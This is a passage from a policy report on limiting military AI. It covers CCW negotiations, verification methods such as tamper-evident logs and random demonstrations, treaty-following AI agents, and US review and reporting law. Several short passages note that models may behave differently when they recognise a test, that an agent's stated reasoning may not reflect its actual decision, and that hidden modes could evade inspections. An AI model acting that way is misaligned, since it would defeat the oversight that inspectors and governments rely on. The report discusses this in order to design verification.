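Rivals would have to negotiate most of these limits with each other, since 128 states cannot sensibly decide how wide a zone India and Pakistan need. One rule could apply everywhere: outside an armed conflict, no weapon may fire on a crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle without a human order. This rule would have prevented the attack on the patrol boat. Because the CCW deals with armed conflict, states would probably have to adopt the rule outside the CCW, perhaps first as a political commitment.

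### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' report. The number of states calling the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument had grown from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly had asked the parties to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiation".

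On 29 October 2026, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, where all member states discuss disarmament, called on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel.

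Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the conference's committee on the subject, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol at the end.

The conference ended a day late, on Saturday 21 November, and agreed to less than either proposal had sought. The parties gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that they postponed the choice between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished. The experts are to recommend one or the other.

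The main positions below come from statements in the United Nations transcript of the September meeting and from Jurist's account of the conference.

| State or group | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary norms; more work on how existing law applies, over several years |
| Russia | Existing law is enough; each state should choose its own form of human control |
| China | New rules within the CCW, under a mandate that every party accepts |
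| United Kingdom | A new mandate with broad support that preserves the September consensus |
| France | A mandate to negotiate would be acceptable, but so might a weaker one |
| Switzerland | A binding instrument, possibly combined with non-binding parts |
| Austria, Belgium, Ireland and the four other states in their group | A binding protocol |

European governments therefore disagreed mainly about how hard to push. China's position is the least clear, since it did not say in its September statement whether the rules should be binding. It was not among the five states that voted against the October resolution.

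Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 supporters during the conference. Jurist describes them more cautiously as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. The total is lower than the 163 votes for the October resolution largely because the resolution did not specify that the instrument should be binding, so a state could vote for it and still prefer guidelines.

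Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could take a more pessimistic view, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The experts can now draft an instrument, whereas previously they could only formulate elements of one. But the United States or Russia can still block a protocol in 2028, and the published outcome does not direct the drafters to consider the risk of escalation. Campaigners told ABC News that armed forces have used drones that strike independently in a few places but have not yet deployed them widely. Deployment could grow considerably in two years.

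### Treaties without the major powers

States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as some states did for landmines. In 1996 the CCW's parties agreed only to restrict anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate a complete ban, and 122 states signed it in December 1997. Norway started a similar process for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, and 107 states adopted a ban in May 2008. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan joined neither treaty.

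The mine ban still achieved a lot. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in them has almost disappeared. The treaties also had some influence on countries that stayed out. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, partly because the political environment made export approval difficult to get. But the United States still sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved anti-personnel mines for it in 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the mine treaty because they fear Russia.

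A mine ban does some good wherever states observe it. A farmer in Mozambique is safer if nobody mines the fields there, whatever Russia does. But limits meant to prevent a war work only if both rivals accept them. If State B joins a treaty on autonomous weapons and State A does not, B has given up weapons and has as much reason to fear A as before. A treaty without the major powers could therefore protect civilians in many countries, and perhaps calm relations between smaller rivals that both join, but it would do little to prevent a war between the United States and China.

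Leaving the CCW would also have drawbacks. At the September meeting, South Africa, which wants treaty negotiations, warned against moving them elsewhere, and India and South Korea also opposed splitting the work between forums. The United States and Russia at least take part in the CCW, and both accepted the September report. Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of the parties can call a conference on a new protocol. Such a conference would start negotiations, but opponents could probably still use the consensus rule to block the result.

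### The case against a treaty

Russia argues that humanitarian law already applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that nobody has made a convincing case for further restrictions. The United States argued more narrowly in 2025 that "human control" is a new term that humanitarian law does not require and that states interpret differently, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. States do interpret it differently. Türkiye, for example, does not accept that control must be constant or direct, so a treaty that relied on the phrase alone would settle very little.

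But this is an argument for more specific rules, such as a maximum number of attacks before a person must approve the next. Austria has replied to Russia that without common rules, each country will interpret existing humanitarian law differently. Even if that law is enough to protect civilians, it may do little to prevent a war, because preventing war is not its purpose.

Another objection is that any definition will soon be out of date. India warned in September that the technology is changing rapidly and that rules should not stigmatise it or hold back legitimate research. The experts tried to make their definition last by basing it on what a system can do, and they left room to revise it. But a definition based on capability may be too broad, as the sensor example shows. Rules about conduct avoid much of this difficulty. A ban on armed drones within 50 km of a border does not have to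 define AI, so it will mean the same thing in ten years.

Opponents also argue that autonomous weapons can be more precise than people, and Russia sees great advantages in them for reducing harm. A machine does not panic or take revenge, and it may identify a warship more reliably than an exhausted sailor. If so, banning all autonomous weapons could lead to more civilian deaths. That is a good reason to prefer two tiers to a complete ban. The argument is much weaker for weapons that target people, because a weapon that aims precisely may still fail to recognise that someone is surrendering.

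Precision can also make war more likely. A weapon that reliably finds and destroys missile launchers makes a disarming first strike more likely to succeed, which lowers c, the losses a state expects from striking first. The more accurate such a weapon is, the stronger the case for keeping it away from a rival's nuclear forces.

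## Verifying that states keep to limits on military AI

Suppose State A and State B agree that their armed vessels will fire on crewed ships only when a person gives the order. The agreement does little to reassure B unless B can tell whether A is complying. Verification means gathering and judging evidence about whether a state is keeping an agreement. For limits on military AI, most of that evidence is in software that the other side cannot see.

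### What an inspector would find on board

Arms inspectors have traditionally counted and measured objects. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, and a warhead gives off radiation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that trained experts can check such measurements independently, but that AI has no comparable measurements. Two drones from the same factory can have identical engines, sensors and guns even if one waits for an operator's order and the other fires by itself. A setting can also switch a single drone between the two modes, and a software update can make an inspection out of date overnight.

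Inspectors could not verify compliance just by reading a system's code. Küsters and Conradie (2026) explain in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* that two systems with the same chips and code can behave very differently, because a language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training. Nobody has a method for showing that an advanced model will never escalate a crisis. Limits on quantity also fail, because a state that promises to keep only 100 copies of a targeting program can make another in seconds.

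### Enough inspection, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, start from a puzzle. Arms races are expensive, so rivals should be able to agree on the same balance of power at a lower cost. The usual explanation for why they don't is fear of secret cheating, but a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman's explanation for why it usually refuses has five steps:

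1. A state keeps an agreement only if it expects to lose more by cheating than it gains.
2. The other side can punish cheating only if it notices. There is therefore a minimum chance of detection, below which no agreement will last.
3. Spies and satellites sometimes provide that chance by themselves. If they don't, the state has to open itself to inspection.
4. Inspectors also learn other things, such as where a base is poorly defended. Beyond a certain level of inspection, the inspecting state would rather use that knowledge to attack or to build up its own forces than keep the agreement.
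5. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the minimum in step 2 is no higher than the maximum in step 4.

A simplified version of their model shows where the minimum comes from. Let s be the chance that a secret effort to acquire the banned weapon succeeds before the next check, and d the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. R is the reward for compliance that a cheater forfeits, G is the value of having the weapon compared with being caught, and k is the cost of the effort. The state keeps the agreement if

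[s + d(1 − s)] × R ≥ s × G − k

Suppose R is 10, G is 18 and k is 1. A battleship takes years to build, so s might be 0.1, and the state has no reason to cheat even if d is zero. A software update takes a night, and if s is 0.5, d must be at least 0.6 to deter cheating. Now suppose that any inspection able to detect more than half of all violations would also show B how to blind A's drones, and B would then prefer to attack. No agreement is possible, because d must be at least 0.6 to prevent cheating but at most 0.5 to prevent an attack, although both sides would be better off with an agreement.

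The model assumes that a state that gains strength by cheating will reveal it to win concessions from its rival. But a hidden autonomous mode may be more useful as a surprise, in which case the real minimum for software would be higher.

History offers some support for this. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without any inspectors, because spies could easily spot one in a dockyard. They did not limit military aircraft, because factories that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have monitored the factories, but Britain feared they would discover how low its stocks of war material were. In the 1990s Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of the palaces he lived in, at a time when the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, although Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes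 by 1996.

These cases show that the trade-off can block an agreement, but not how often it is the main obstacle. For instance, the trade-off does not explain why New START lapsed, since both sides had already accepted that treaty's inspections. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that verification matters only once both sides are open to a deal. A neutral inspectorate could in principle avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state was complying. But both sides would have to trust it, and the United States reportedly used UN inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence.

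### Numbers, functions and places

States can use satellites to check a limit on the number of large uncrewed ships, but not a limit that covers only autonomous ones. Negotiators can avoid this problem by making the limit cover every armed uncrewed ship, whatever software it runs. Small military drones, like interwar military aircraft, are hard to tell from civilian ones.

The trade-off is worst for limits on functions, such as a ban on firing without a human order. To verify such a ban, B would have to examine the targeting software, and would also learn what kinds of boat it fails to recognise.

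Limits on where weapons may go require the least cooperation to verify. If A's drones must stay 50 km from the border, B can watch the zone with its own radar, without either side learning anything about the other's software. The zone gives B only minutes of warning. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, that is not a reason to reject an agreement that B can monitor well, because A could move just as fast without one.

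Crude limits are generally easier to verify than precise ones. Coe and Vaynman observe that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles to avoid having to tell military ones from civilian ones, but this would have sacrificed much of the civilian economy. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the general dilemma of restricting a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. A ban on all drones along a short stretch of disputed border would restrict civilian use far less than a nationwide ban.

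### One treaty with inspectors and one without

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can reduce the trade-off. It banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, many of which had mobile launchers that satellites could lose track of. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspecting missile facilities at any time and almost anywhere. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept such inspections of their own factories either.

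In the second round, the United States proposed access to only one production site, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type but reveal no technical details of permitted ones. Inspectors also measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish the SS-20, which the treaty banned, from the SS-25, which it allowed and which looked the same from outside. American officials knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations but judged the arrangement good enough. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Inspections ended in 2001, as planned. The United States later accused Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

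The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a class of weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president admitted the military's role only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme, later said he had believed that the United States was cheating too, until he toured American sites in December 1991.

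In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. It argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence and commercial secrets, a clear example of the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* attributes the convention's lack of verification to the mix of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills, and the civilian uses of biology. These obstacles are at least as great for military AI.

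Inspections were not the only difference between the treaties. Missiles are large and come from a few factories, so cheating on the INF Treaty would have been harder even without inspections. A right to inspect also achieves little if nobody uses it. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, the treaty's procedure for investigating suspected cheating at short notice. The most important part of the INF example for military AI is its sensor, which checked one fact and revealed almost nothing else.

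### Methods for checking military AI

Satellites can observe ships, launchers and data centres, and the technology is mature. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with making the 1972 limits on missiles possible after similar talks had failed in 1964. Satellites reveal little about software, but military exercises can reveal more. If a state's drones keep choosing targets while their radio links are silent, observers have good evidence that the drones have an autonomous mode. If the drones never do this, observers have learned little, because the state can leave the mode off whenever anyone is watching.

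Inspectors could check whether a weapon needs an outside signal to fire. Engineers might fit the firing circuit with a sealed lock that opens only when it receives a coded order by radio. Inspectors would examine the seal and the circuit, but not the targeting software. A state could still replace the circuit after they left, or have a remote computer send the code automatically, since the lock would open for any correct code, whether or not a person sent it. Nuclear inspectors have long used seals, but a lock of this kind would need years of testing by both sides.

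Restrictions built into the chips themselves are further off. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes them as possible in principle but likely to take several years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that inspecting military factories for dangerous new weapons could be feasible in two to four years, with a lack of political will and privacy concerns as the main barriers.

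State A's drones could keep tamper-evident logs of their sensor readings, their software's decisions and any human orders. Each entry would include a hash, a short code calculated from that entry and the previous hash, so changing one entry would change every later hash. If a drone sent state B its latest hash every minute, B would learn nothing about the contents, but A could not rewrite the record later without B noticing. If the drone fired on B's patrol boat at 02:14, A could then show B the entries for those minutes as evidence that no officer ordered the shot. If the drone sent hashes only on the hour, A would have 46 minutes to alter the entries before the next one.

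The mathematics is decades old, but armed forces would have to adapt it to weapons. A drone that transmits every minute also cannot stay hidden. A could feed the log false data from the start or claim that the record was lost when the drone sank. Even so, Küsters and Conradie suggest that a treaty could restrict systems that leave no trail connecting their actions to human decisions. Negotiators would find it easier to agree on whether such a trail exists than on what autonomy means.

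**Monitoring large computing facilities** is suited to verifying limits on the largest models, such as those that might advise a general staff. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how a state uses thousands of AI chips over several months. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

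The sensors can help inspectors check whether a state has declared all its computing. Suppose a facility runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and its power use is consistent with that total. The operator declares what it computed, and inspectors repeat samples of the work on computers that both sides trust. If the declared work accounts for only 6 million chip-hours, the state has to explain the other 1.2 million. It could evade the check by using a hidden data centre or by disguising forbidden work as permitted work. Baker and colleagues expect that states will probably be able to get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but their effectiveness is unclear.

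*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require a state to switch off its chips if inspectors cannot be confident about what the chips are doing. It is much easier to verify that a computer is off than that it is being used as agreed, but armed forces are unlikely to agree to switch off computers they depend on. B could not learn much from any of these methods about a small drone, which can run its software on a few chips.

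**Demonstrations.** State A's vessel could meet a target boat under agreed conditions while state B's officers watch whether it waits for a human order before firing. Navies could organise this now. A might install special software on vessels it knows will be tested, so B should choose them at random on the morning of the test. If 10 of A's 40 vessels have a forbidden mode, a random sample of four has a 70% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling helps only if the test triggers the mode, and engineers can design the mode to stay hidden until a war begins. Some advanced models also change their behaviour when they recognise a test, even when nobody designed them to.

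These methods work better together. Three independent checks that each had a 40% chance of exposing a violation would together have a 78% chance, which is above the 60% minimum in the earlier example. But a mode that stays off until war begins could evade several checks at once, so the real figure would be lower.

### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

The Institute for Law & AI has published a proposal, *Treaty-Following AI* (2025), to build treaty compliance into the AI itself. Two or more states would agree on a treaty and promise to deploy only AI agents that carry out their government's instructions unless doing so would breach it. The idea is an international version of law-following AI, the subject of O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues' *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

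Suppose a treaty bans interference with nuclear command networks, and an officer tells an AI agent to map a rival's military computers. Before acting, the agent would look for provisions that might apply and work out what they could mean. If the text was unclear, it might consult the rulings of a tribunal set up under the treaty. It would then estimate the risk that the plan would breach the treaty and refuse if that risk was above an agreed level. It might instead offer to map only the computers that have nothing to do with nuclear forces.

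If this worked, states could accept less intrusive inspections, because the limit would be built into the agents. The limit would also stop an agent from breaking the treaty on its own initiative to help its government, a violation that a rival could easily mistake for one the government had ordered.

AI systems already have some of the legal skill needed to interpret treaties. AI-written submissions to the 2025 Jessup competition, an international law contest, received average to superior scores, although judges found their substantive analysis deficient. A bigger problem may be that governments will probably want agents that choose whichever reading of a treaty suits them. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to read a treaty in good faith, according to the ordinary meaning of its words in context and in light of its purpose, but this can leave more than one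 defensible reading. For example, mapping a network might or might not count as "interference". Two states' agents could then follow the same treaty in different ways, and each state might accuse the other of cheating. Detailed definitions and a tribunal would help.

Interpreters must also consider how the parties have applied the treaty, so a state could mislead AI agents that interpret it by publishing false accounts of what the parties have done. The pro-Russian Pravda network already produces as many as 10,000 articles a day, probably in part to influence language models. States could reduce this danger by restricting the agents to an authenticated set of documents.

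Proving that an agent will obey a treaty is harder. Its written reasoning may not show how it reached its decision, and it may obey the treaty only when it detects a test. Even an obedient agent would reassure B only if B could confirm that A had deployed it, had not altered it since, and was not using an unrestricted agent in another department. *Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges these problems. Verifying any limit on functions raises much the same problems, so for now the proposal depends on the kind of verification it is meant to make less necessary.

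Such agents could still help a government that wants to keep its promises, because they would make accidental breaches less likely. *Treaty-Following AI* recommends that states accept legal responsibility for what their agents do, partly because a sophisticated agent might otherwise conclude that a treaty between states does not bind it.

### Limits that need little inspection

States can do without intrusive inspections when they would notice a breach anyway or when cheating would bring little advantage. They would notice breaches of exclusion zones on land and at the surface of the sea, and of caps on large uncrewed ships. They would also notice breaches of some rules of conduct, such as a requirement that a drone broadcast a warning and wait before it fires on a crewed boat. The crew will know whether they heard a warning, and their radio recordings can support their account. Such evidence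 comes too late to prevent the first breach, but the prospect of exposure gives the state operating the drone a reason to comply.

A pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launches meets the second condition for most governments, because few would gain much by secretly giving that decision to a machine. In the formula, if s × G is smaller than k, a state will keep its promise even if nobody can check. A cap can also reduce the gain from cheating more than a ban does. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero. Five hidden autonomous vessels would matter little if each side were allowed 100, but they could decide a clash if neither side were supposed to have any.

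Cheating on a ban on autonomous modes in small drones, or on software that tracks missile submarines, could be valuable and almost impossible to detect. A state should therefore not plan its defences on the assumption that its rival will comply with such a ban. For submarines, exclusion zones around their bases are a better approach, because the other side has some chance of detecting an uncrewed vessel but almost none of detecting the software that analyses its data.

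## Domestic law on how armed forces adopt and use AI

A state's own lawyers, officials and legislators can often check whether it is following a limit it has adopted on military AI, even when a rival cannot. Suppose the US Navy proposes an armed uncrewed vessel like State A's, along with software that advises officers on crewed ships about which approaching boats are hostile. American rules normally require a legal review, senior approval and realistic tests before the vessel goes on patrol, and Congress must receive reports on some of these steps. Most of these requirements do not apply to the advisory software.

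### The legal review of a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty with more than 170 parties, requires a state to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), some states at the treaty negotiations proposed an international body to assess new weapons, but the idea won little support, so each state reviews its own weapons. The United States, India, Pakistan, Israel and Iran have not joined the protocol, though the Pentagon's own rules require legal reviews.

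A military lawyer reviewing the vessel would ask whether any treaty bans it, whether its missile causes unnecessary suffering, and whether it can tell warships from fishing boats where the navy expects to use it. The lawyer can find the design unlawful or recommend conditions, such as keeping the vessel out of shipping lanes. The Lieber Institute argues that a finding of unlawfulness should override any advice in favour of the weapon, but that officials can still reject a lawful weapon for other reasons.

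The lawyer may never review the advisory software, because it may not count as a weapon, means or method of warfare. The Lieber Institute prefers a functional approach, in which the reviewer asks whether international law regulates anything the system does. Under this approach the software would get a review, because it helps to select targets, an activity that humanitarian law regulates. This seems right, because a wrong label can lead to the same sailors' deaths whether it appears on an officer's screen or inside a drone.

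Updates can escape review because Article 36 covers only "new" weapons. Developers change AI systems constantly, and the Lieber Institute compares buying them to buying a service rather than a product. Suppose a lawyer approves an armed, AI-controlled vessel in January and the navy installs 25 small updates by December. None of the updates makes the vessel look like a new weapon, but the December version may respond quite differently to a swerving boat. A state could define what triggers a new review. For instance, engineers might replay 10,000 recorded encounters after each update and call the lawyer back if the vessel fires in any case where it previously held its fire.

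Even a thorough legal review does not normally cover whether a weapon makes war more likely. Article 36 does refer to "any other rule of international law", which could include the UN Charter. But whether a particular shot breaches the Charter depends on where it was fired and what had happened beforehand, which a lawyer studying a design cannot know. Many weapons that frighten rivals, such as drones that reliably find mobile missile launchers, are also lawful.

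A government could add a separate escalation review, run mainly by intelligence analysts and diplomats. They would ask how a rival would detect an AI system, what it would look like on the rival's radar, whether it threatens nuclear forces, and what the rival would probably do if it malfunctioned. Publishing how the reviews work, but not their results, would also be a confidence-building measure. The Lieber Institute makes this point about legal reviews.

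### Approval inside the Pentagon

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in American weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a person might judge the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which could then operate by itself.

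Under the 2023 version of the directive, the navy would need approval from the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before it formally developed the vessel. It would need approval again before fielding the vessel, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The directive calls for tests in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The vessel would have to stay within the time and area its commander intended, or stop and request instructions. Engineers would also have to retest its software after changes, which partly fills the gap in Article 36.

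The exemptions from senior review are wide. They cover weapons that only engage targets a person has selected, and operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks. The 2023 version added a similar exemption for supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vessels against "materiel targets". A crewed patrol boat is arguably such a target, because the missile is aimed at the hull. The navy could therefore say its vessel was defending itself and skip the senior review as long as an operator was watching, even if the vessel fired too fast for the operator to intervene.

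The directive also leaves out cyber capabilities and software that is not part of a weapon, so it doesn't require approval for an AI agent that breaks into foreign networks or for the advisory program. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". This matters because the label can determine whether three senior officials see the proposal.

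The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, for an "urgent military need". Some exception like this is reasonable, because a force under attack cannot wait months for signatures. But needs are most likely to seem urgent in a crisis, which is also when an untested weapon near a rival's ships is most dangerous.

The directive is an internal order, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update by 3 September and a review every year after that. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Secretary Hegseth in a letter what would happen if the update sped up fielding or shortened testing. He warned of friendly fire and civilian harm, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*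 (2026). The update was still pending in July, and it may change any of the steps described here.

### What Congress has required, and what it may require

A statute is harder to change than a directive. Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act almost every year, and recent ones have contained many provisions on AI. The act now in force, for fiscal year 2026, covers some software that Directive 3000.09 does not. According to Basumallik and colleagues, section 1533 requires a standard method by June 2027 for assessing the AI models the department uses, and assessments of its major systems by January 2028.

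A system is "major" if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. This threshold makes sense for office software but not for advice on war. A model that 30 planners use to prepare options for a conflict with China could affect far more lives than one that 50,000 clerks use to write emails, but only the second is certain to be assessed. Congress could fix this by also counting as major any system used for advice on the use of force, however few people use it.

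The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill for fiscal year 2027 goes much further. The committee approved it 18 to 9 in June 2026, and it would create the first detailed statutory framework for autonomous weapons and military AI, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* and Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The table lists the bill's main provisions, mostly as quoted or summarised in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The right-hand column assesses how each would affect the risk of accidental war.

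| Subject | The committee's text | Effect on the risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | The department must "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" | Small, since the phrase can still permit firing without an order |
| Responsibility | Commanders must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" | Mostly indirect, by giving commanders a reason for care |
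| Lethal force | No use of AI to apply it "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment" | Depends on the same phrase |
| Control | Human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, and fail-safes for manual control | Could stop a second shot |
| Records | Systems must keep their target selection data and logic | Could help show a rival that a shot was a mistake |
| Testing | Systems must work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries" | Fewer mistaken shots |
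| Incidents | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Faults found before a crisis |

The text would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. But it urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, so the committee plainly did not intend to slow their adoption much.

The duty to keep records may do the most to prevent escalation, because after a mistaken shot the navy could quickly establish what the vessel had detected and whether anyone had ordered it to fire. "Ultimate human responsibility" is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because a commander can be responsible for a shot that nobody had time to prevent.

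The framework largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) requires that operators "retain the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences or behaviors". The required level of human judgement depends on the risk to the department's own personnel and to civilians. An uncrewed vessel on the open sea near a rival's fleet puts few people in either group at risk, so it could qualify for a low level of human judgement even though a single error there might start a war. One added line could make the required level depend on the risk of escalation as well.

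Testing also costs money. The committee would give much of the work to the Pentagon's office for operational testing, but the Arms Control Association reports that the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The committee's text also doesn't mention the directive's waivers, and Basumallik and colleagues consider it unclear whether those waivers would remain available.

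The House took a lighter approach. Its draft gave the department a year to update its policy and required it "to preserve existing human command responsibility", including through procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and can terminate the use of force. A separate House bill would go further on one point. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that for five years commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, except in missile defence. This rule would extend to ordinary targets the kind of independent check that is so important for nuclear warning, and it would probably prevent more mistaken attacks than a general duty to exercise judgement.

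On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a compromise between its own bill and the bill the House passed on 22 July. The House copy of the compromise, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), includes section 226, "Operational autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels", which could directly affect a vessel like the navy's. Other sections cover the operational testing office and its annual reports, and standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones. It is unclear how much of the Senate committee's framework on human judgement and responsibility the compromise keeps. Basumallik and colleagues warned in July that the final wording might differ substantially from both drafts.

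The compromise was still a bill when its text was released, and it won't bind the navy unless both chambers pass it and the president signs it. Even then, a court is unlikely to hear a complaint that an admiral used too little judgement. Congress's practical means of enforcement is its control of money, which it sometimes uses in minor ways. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the Senate version restricts officials' travel until they meet certain objectives. A similar clause could withhold funds for a new fleet until the incident repository is running.

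### What legislators find out, and when

Legislators can object to a weapon only if they know about it. Congress has gradually added reporting requirements for autonomous weapons to its older ones for military operations.

| What the executive must report | When | Where the duty comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to Directive 3000.09, and the reasons | Within 30 days | Defence act for 2024 |
| Approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons, including those with waivers | Every year until the end of 2029 | Defence act for 2025 |
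| A waiver of the directive, with the reason, the system and the expected duration | Within 30 days | Defence act for 2026, section 1061 |
| Sensitive operations, including some lethal ones outside declared war zones | Within 48 hours | Title 10 of the US Code |
| Sending forces into hostilities | Within 48 hours | War Powers Resolution of 1973 |

Thirty days is a long time in a crisis. If the deputy secretary waived the review for the vessel on 1 June, the committees might not hear of it until 1 July, by which time the vessel could have patrolled near a rival's coast for weeks. A 48-hour deadline would add little work for the department, since the notice describes a decision it has already written down. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that the department need not tell Congress when a waiver lasts longer than expected, so a temporary exception could continue for years. They recommend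 updating Congress on extended and open-ended waivers.

The notice of a waiver must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. If the notice became public, rivals would learn that the United States had suspended its normal checks on a particular weapon. That could alarm them, or it might reassure them if the waiver was clearly a short-term measure against someone else. The possibility of publication gives the deputy secretary a reason to be careful about granting a waiver.

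The legal scholar Ashley Deeks describes a deeper obstacle in *The Double Black Box* (2025). One black box is the software, whose reasoning even its operators may not understand. The other is the secrecy around national security, which hides decisions from the public, the courts and most legislators. Each makes the other worse. For example, a senator with a security clearance might read in an annex that the vessel made the right decision in 99.2% of tests. The senator could not show the figure to an independent engineer, and the officer giving the briefing might not know why the vessel failed in the other 0.8%. If those failures all involved small boats that swerved, the senator would not learn this important fact from the average.

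Deeks has suggested borrowing from the law on covert action, under which the president must approve an operation in writing and inform the intelligence committees. Applied to the riskiest military AI, this would make one elected politician personally answerable for decisions such as letting machines fire without orders near a nuclear-armed rival. Officials would have to explain the risk in plain words to someone whose political career could suffer if things went wrong. The secrecy would remain, however, and committees that learn of covert operations have seldom stopped them. Legislators could make the briefings more useful by hiring a few engineers with security clearances and requiring separate test results for each type of encounter, since a good average can hide dangerous behavior in some types.

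### Do uncrewed operations count as hostilities?

Once the vessel has fired, the War Powers Resolution may apply. Congress passed it over President Nixon's veto to regain some control over decisions to go to war. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours of introducing US armed forces into "hostilities" or a situation where they are clearly imminent. Unless Congress authorises the operation, the president must end it within 60 days of when the report was submitted or due, with up to 30 more days to withdraw troops safely.

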